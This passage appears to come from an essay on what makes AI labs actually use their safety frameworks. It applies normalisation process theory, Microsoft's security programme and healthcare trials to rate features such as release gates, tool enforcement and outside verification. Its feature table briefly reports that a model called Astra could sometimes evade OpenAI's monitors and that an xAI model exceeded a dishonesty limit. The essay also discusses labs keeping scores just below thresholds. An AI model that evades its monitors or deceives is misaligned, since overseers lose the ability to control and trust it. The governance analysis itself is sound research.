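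After the break-in, Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative. By April 2025 it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Every employee's performance review now covers security, and 99 per cent of staff have completed compulsory training, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative*. The effort is large, but these figures don't measure whether break-ins have become less likely. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, an opinion article, disputes Microsoft's claim that this is the largest such effort in history, pointing out that the company didn't halt development of its main products as it had in 2002.

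The programme was still running in July 2026, when Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) warned that attackers were using advanced AI models to find flaws faster. To keep exemptions from weakening the rules over time, Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* recommends that a team unable to meet a security policy request a temporary exception, with a written reason, a plan for complying and an expiry date.

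## Which features predict that a framework will be used inside an AI lab?

Microsoft's ban on certain functions and New York's hiring law were both compulsory, but the ban changed daily work much more. Microsoft's engineers learned within minutes that they had used a banned function, while New York employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them. Compulsion alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. A theory from health research about what else matters helps explain which features of a safety framework might lead engineers to use it.

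### How a new practice becomes routine

Carl May and Tracy Finch set out normalisation process theory in 2009 to explain how a new practice becomes an ordinary part of work. The theory grew out of a puzzle about telemedicine, the treatment of patients at a distance. *Development of a theory of implementation and integration* (May, Mair and colleagues, 2009) reports that health services seemed to have adopted it widely, but clinics often didn't use it routinely, even where professionals liked it and politicians backed it. May and his colleagues built the theory from qualitative studies of health care but meant it to apply to other organisations too.

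On this theory, a practice becomes routine through four kinds of work. If a lab introduces a test for dangerous cyber ability, engineers have to understand what the test is for and how it differs from the security checks they already run (coherence). Someone has to take charge of it, and colleagues have to accept it as a proper part of their jobs (cognitive participation). People with the right skills, tools and computing power have to run it (collective action). They also have to judge whether it is worth running and improve it if it isn't (reflexive monitoring). May and colleagues add that a practice lasts only while people keep putting effort into it. For example, *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, a review that applied the theory, found that checklist completion became less consistent in the studies that followed it over time.

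*Testing normalization process theory in a randomized trial of mental health clinics* (Williams, Choy-Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the theory in 21 clinics in the western United States. The clinics were introducing software that collects reports of symptoms from young patients or their carers before each session and alerts the therapist if treatment isn't going as expected. Every clinic got the software, training and technical help free. Eleven clinics, chosen at random, also got a year of training and coaching for their managers. Fidelity to the method was 23 per cent in the clinics with coached managers and only 3 per cent in those that got just the software, training and technical help.

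Six months after the coaching ended, therapists in the coached clinics scored about one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire covering the four kinds of work. The researchers estimated from the software's logs that a clinic with a high score was about three times as likely as one with a low score to still be using the software a month later, and almost 16 times as likely after 16 months.

The researchers assigned the coaching at random, so the trial is good evidence that coaching managers changes how staff take up a practice. It is weaker evidence that the four kinds of work keep a practice going. The analysis covered only 19 clinics, and therapists whose clinic had already stopped using the software would naturally report little commitment to it. The researchers counted a clinic as using the software if a single patient completed a questionnaire that month, and even high-scoring clinics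 met this standard only about half the time.

In healthcare, reminders seem to change professionals' behaviour more reliably than persuasion does. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* (Johnson and May, 2015) examined 67 systematic reviews of attempts to change what health professionals do. Reminders, which prompt a doctor or nurse at the moment of acting, improved practice in 14 of the 18 reviews that studied them alone. Persuasion, such as media campaigns or local consensus-building, usually had less clear results. Johnson and May concluded that changes in behaviour tend to follow changes in structure and action, not changes in belief. This is consistent with the experiment in which reading a code of ethics had no detectable effect on developers' choices. But the reviews overlapped and often studied several measures at once. Persuasion also did well in reviews of clinical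 guidelines.

Finch, Girling and colleagues (2018) developed the questionnaire that the clinics used in *Improving the normalization of complex interventions*. They tested it in six projects, where the overall score had a correlation of 0.48 with how far people considered the new practice a normal part of their work. That leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Collective action alone, which includes training, resources, management support and ease of fitting the practice into existing work, also had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.30 for cognitive participation and 0.28 for reflexive monitoring. The same people answered all the questions, so these figures may partly reflect general enthusiasm. They are still a reason to pay particular attention to the practical conditions.

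### Nine features to check

The table lists nine features that might predict whether a lab's staff will use a rule. An auditor with access to the lab could check each one. The last column rates how well the cases support each feature as a predictor of use, not of safety.

| Feature | What an auditor would look for | Cases in favour | Cases against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite trigger | A condition that two people would apply in the same way | Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the model was safely below a threshold | xAI released a coding model that exceeded its numerical limit on dishonesty | Moderate |
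| Release gate | Work that cannot continue until someone has checked and approved it | The university's architecture reviews; Microsoft's final security review | The US Defense Department certified systems on unchecked assertions | Moderate |
| Named person able to stop work | A named post with written authority | Microsoft's security advisors; OpenAI's teams that respond to monitoring alerts | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra although its safety advisers cannot block a release | Weak |
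| Enforcement by tools | Software that blocks or flags a breach | Microsoft's banned functions; reminders in medicine | Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors | Fairly strong |
| Fit with existing workflow | A step inside a process that staff already follow | The university's yearly funding round; fairness checks added to privacy reviews | Microsoft's security pushes, which halted normal work | Moderate |
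| Budgeted time and compute | Staff hours and computing power in the project plan | OpenAI's monitoring, which has its own compute; superficial fairness tests where teams lacked time | The Defense Department's $318 million without an effective architecture programme | Moderate, but not enough alone |
| Freedom to adapt the method but not the requirement | A fixed duty that a team cannot drop by itself | An Australian hospital's surgical checklist | Microsoft's ban, which fixed the method too | Weak |
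| Outside verification | An outsider who sees the work and can impose a penalty | The US nuclear industry's safety body; British testers' reports to OpenAI | New York's bias audits; certificates for environmental management | Mixed |
| A cost that rivals share | The same duty for competing labs | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing its competitors | Anthropic later delayed training on its own | Weak, except perhaps for very expensive rules |

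These ratings are judgements based mostly on case studies. No study has varied one feature inside an AI lab while keeping the others the same, and the features tend to occur together. Microsoft's process had at least five of them, so we can't tell from its success which mattered most.

The evidence is strongest for tools, because it comes from more than one field and includes many controlled studies in medicine. Tools also need the least ongoing effort, because nobody has to remember the rule. The Dutch survey's finding on project assessments gives some indirect support for gates, although not all of those assessments could stop a project.

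A gate works much better if the check happens while people can still change the product. Deng and colleagues recommend building responsible AI checks into product reviews, experiment tracking, model evaluations and launch gates, and warn against leaving the work until just before deployment. They also describe companies in finance, hiring and health care that made fairness testing a formal requirement but seldom assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Such a company could have a gate but no budget for the work, so its testing would probably stay improvised.

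At the Australian hospital, a compulsory rule didn't fit the working day. The hospital had required a version of the surgical checklist since 2012, according to *Using normalisation process theory to evaluate the implementation of a complex intervention* (Gillespie, Harbeck and colleagues, 2018). Compliance reached 70 per cent for the checks just before the first cut, but observers never saw teams do the closing checks. One reason was that nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists often couldn't all be present at the same time. Staff helped design a new method in which a nurse did the opening checks and passed on anything important, and a designated person led each later stage. Six months later, only 59 of 150 staff answered a survey, and about 78 per cent of them thought the method was easy to fit into their work. The survey didn't measure how many checks teams completed.

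The hospital's experience also suggests that letting teams adapt the method but not the requirement can be difficult, because the two can be hard to separate. If the requirement is that the whole team talks, letting a nurse pass on the results changes the requirement too. A lab that lets teams choose their own cyber tests would have the same problem if a team chose a quicker test that could not detect what the rule was meant to find.

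Outside verification has a mixed record partly because, according to Deng and colleagues, an evaluator isn't truly independent when the company pays for the evaluation and sets its terms. An auditor who finds a skipped test may also have no way to make the company run it. The nuclear industry's safety body, by contrast, had a regulator's backing.

The clinic trial is good evidence that management support matters, but it isn't in the table because leaders at almost every lab say they support safety. Budgets and written authority to stop work are easier to check, and leaders who grant both give up money and some control.

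Normalisation process theory explains most of the list. A definite trigger should help engineers understand their task. A named person gives them someone to answer to, and freedom to adapt the method makes it easier for them to accept the practice as their own. Gates, tools, budgets and a good fit with existing work make the task easier to do or harder to skip. Outside verification can show people whether their work is good.

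The theory barely covers rivals, though, and mainly concerns people who are trying to make a practice work. An executive who reads a worrying test result and releases the model anyway may fully understand the rule. The features that make a practice routine should therefore predict whether engineers run a test better than they predict whether a bad result delays a launch. Whether the launch is delayed depends more on who can stop it and what the company would lose by delaying it.

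### Three rules compared

We can test the list on three rules with known histories: TOGAF's step-by-step method (the ADM), a bare principle that "our AI shall be fair", and the cyber thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| Feature | TOGAF's ADM | "Our AI shall be fair" | OpenAI's cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite trigger | No | No | Partly: written levels, but no numbers |
| Release gate | Partly: architects oversee projects | No | Yes: reports before release |
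| Named person able to stop work | No | No | Partly: the chief executive, but not the safety advisers |
| Enforcement by tools | No | No | Partly: automated tests, but no automatic block |
| Fit with existing workflow | No | No | Yes: tests come before a launch |
| Budgeted time and compute | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Freedom to adapt only the method | No: users may change anything | No: nothing is fixed | Partly: OpenAI also interprets the requirement |
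| Outside verification | No: certificates cover people, not projects | No | Partly: when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
| A cost that rivals share | Hardly relevant | No | Partly: other labs have thresholds, but not the same ones |

From these ratings, we would expect architects to learn the ADM and write documents while projects carry on much as before, which is close to what Kotusev found. Architects at the university he studied ignored the ADM but used their own reviews, which had gates, named approvers and a place in the yearly budget. These features may not be the only reason the reviews were used, because the university was also free to design them for itself.

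A fairness principle alone should produce little regular testing. Any testing would depend on committed individuals, scandals or fear of the law, and most studies from before 2022 describe something like this. Since then, testing seems to have become more regular at companies that added specialists, software and procedures to their principles. The list would predict this, but public concern about AI was growing over the same years and could have led companies both to make these additions and to test more regularly.

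From the list, we would expect OpenAI's cyber thresholds to lead to regular testing and to safeguards that still allow a launch. We would also expect disputes in which OpenAI adopts the reading that lets it proceed, because the wording is open to interpretation and the company judges its own compliance. The list gives much less reason to expect a long halt. OpenAI tested its models and limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, and in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex it took the reading under which it needed no further safeguards. It has not yet faced a clear test of its promise to halt development.

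The features in the table, however, could not have predicted OpenAI's most expensive changes, which followed the Hugging Face breach. An accident can make people care about a risk overnight, whatever the rules are. The table might be more useful for predicting which of those changes will last. For example, OpenAI's automatic shutdown of jobs that reach the internet should outlast a general resolution to be more careful.

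All three outcomes were known before the ratings, so the comparison shows only that the list can fit past cases. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework allows a fairer test. Someone could rate each new rule on the day OpenAI publishes it, record which rules they expect staff to follow, and check a year later. Two people would need to do the ratings separately, because a word such as "partly" is vague enough to let a rater adjust a prediction.

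### How far does the comparison with enterprise architecture hold?

Companies that adopted TOGAF got a method that outsiders had written for every kind of organisation. AI labs write their own frameworks, so the rules should fit the work better and be easier for staff to accept. But if a lab's policy team writes a rule without involving the people who train models, those people may find it as foreign as the university's project teams found TOGAF. A lab that writes its own framework can also change any rule that becomes inconvenient.

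The two kinds of framework also have different purposes. Enterprise architecture is meant to coordinate a company's own systems, and when it fails, the company itself bears most of the harm, through duplicate software and wasted projects. Even so, the benefits are hard to achieve. In the Dutch survey by Foorthuis and colleagues, 74 per cent of those who answered thought architecture was good for giving insight into an organisation's complexity, but only 29 per cent thought it was good for controlling it. A lab's failure could mostly harm people outside the company, so the lab has less self-interest in following its rules and outsiders have more reason to check that it does.

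This difference matters when an organisation abandons a framework. The university lost little by discarding the ADM, because it found another way to plan its systems. A lab that discards a safety threshold might replace it with something better, but if it doesn't, nobody may notice the problem until it has caused harm. Evidence that organisations do well after ignoring TOGAF is therefore no reason to expect labs to be safe after ignoring their own rules.

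Catastrophes are also rare, so labs get very little feedback on whether their safeguards work. An architect can see within a few years that two departments have bought the same software, but a lab can run the wrong biological tests for years without a disaster, and its staff may come to think the tests are adequate or pointless. In the theory's terms, this lack of feedback makes reflexive monitoring difficult. A lab can partly make up for it by studying near misses, hiring people to attack its safeguards, and sharing what it learns with other labs. Deng and colleagues point out that AI companies lack the well-established ways of learning from failures that other safety-critical industries have.

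Finally, there are only a few leading labs. Their executives can attend to individual models, and journalists and regulators can follow each major release, which was never possible with thousands of corporate IT departments. But with so few labs, researchers can't easily work out which features affect whether a framework is used. Deng and colleagues say the labs' fast pace and high stakes may create problems that don't occur in established technology companies.

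Several lessons apply regardless of who wrote the framework or what it is for. Certificates, job titles and documents are weak evidence that anyone has changed how they work. A check has more influence before a decision than after it. Teams that certify their own compliance tend to report that they comply. If users can change every part of a framework, no one can tell whether they are following it. Evidence from software security and surgery independently supports most of these lessons. In both fields, as in AI, other people may suffer if staff skip a step.

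Other lessons don't transfer to AI labs. Enterprise architects failed partly because they tried to describe a whole organisation before changing any of it, whereas frontier safety frameworks concentrate on a few dangers. The low rate at which companies followed TOGAF therefore doesn't predict how often AI labs will follow their frameworks. The Dutch survey's ranking of techniques may not apply to AI labs either, because its respondents worked mainly on ordinary business systems and were rating compliance with rules that seldom threatened a major product.

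### Do precise thresholds invite evasion?

A lab that must act when a model scores 50 per cent has a reason to keep the score just below that. It could train the model on similar questions, choose an easier test, or stop investigating once the result is acceptable. Karnofsky's argument about the pressure on Anthropic's staff suggests that even honest people may lean towards the convenient answer.

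Labs are still tempted to evade vague rules, and the evasion is harder to see. Outsiders could catch xAI's breach because its limit was a number. Deng and colleagues cite research on US discrimination law which found that vague legal duties encouraged employers to set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even when the employers' practices hadn't changed.

Labs can make precise thresholds harder to evade by using several tests and replacing any that go out of date, as OpenAI did for Astra. They can also treat an unclear result as reaching the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and let someone who doesn't gain from the launch judge the results. Matching the consequence to the strength of the evidence helps too. A doubtful score might require stronger filters, which a lab can add without abandoning a launch, while stronger evidence might require a halt.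 Staff would then have less reason to resist an early warning.

These measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because a lab facing a long pause could still lobby its independent judge or rewrite the rule. The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but it doesn't justify having no definite trigger.

### Are the easiest rules the least important?

The list favours rules that a computer can check or that fit easily into existing work, which may not be the ones that matter most for safety. Microsoft's ban on certain functions was much easier to check than threat modelling, which its security team valued more. An AI lab can confirm that employees use multi-factor authentication much more easily than it can confirm that they have looked hard for an unfamiliar way a model could cause a disaster.

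There is good evidence for this objection. Johnson and May found that reminders usually improved professional practice, but only 4 of the 11 reviews that reported patients' outcomes found a benefit. This shows that it is easier to get people to follow a rule than to show that anyone is better off. It doesn't show that the reminders were useless, because patients' health depends on many other things and some of the studies may have been too small to detect a benefit. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI tools mostly address a model's outputs and give little coverage to earlier choices, such as what problem to solve and how to label the data. A team could run every available test on a hiring model without asking whether the company should automate the decision.

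Easy rules can still be worth having, because automatic checks like Microsoft's leave experts more time for problems that need judgement. But managers may think a lab is safe because it has excellent scores on the easy rules, and then see less need for the difficult work.

Rules that are difficult to use need a different kind of support. Software can't make someone imagine a new danger, but a lab can give a team time to look for one, require the team's findings before a training run starts, and have an expert from outside the project challenge them. Auditors should rate a rule's importance separately from how likely staff are to use it, and look hardest at rules that are both important and difficult to use.
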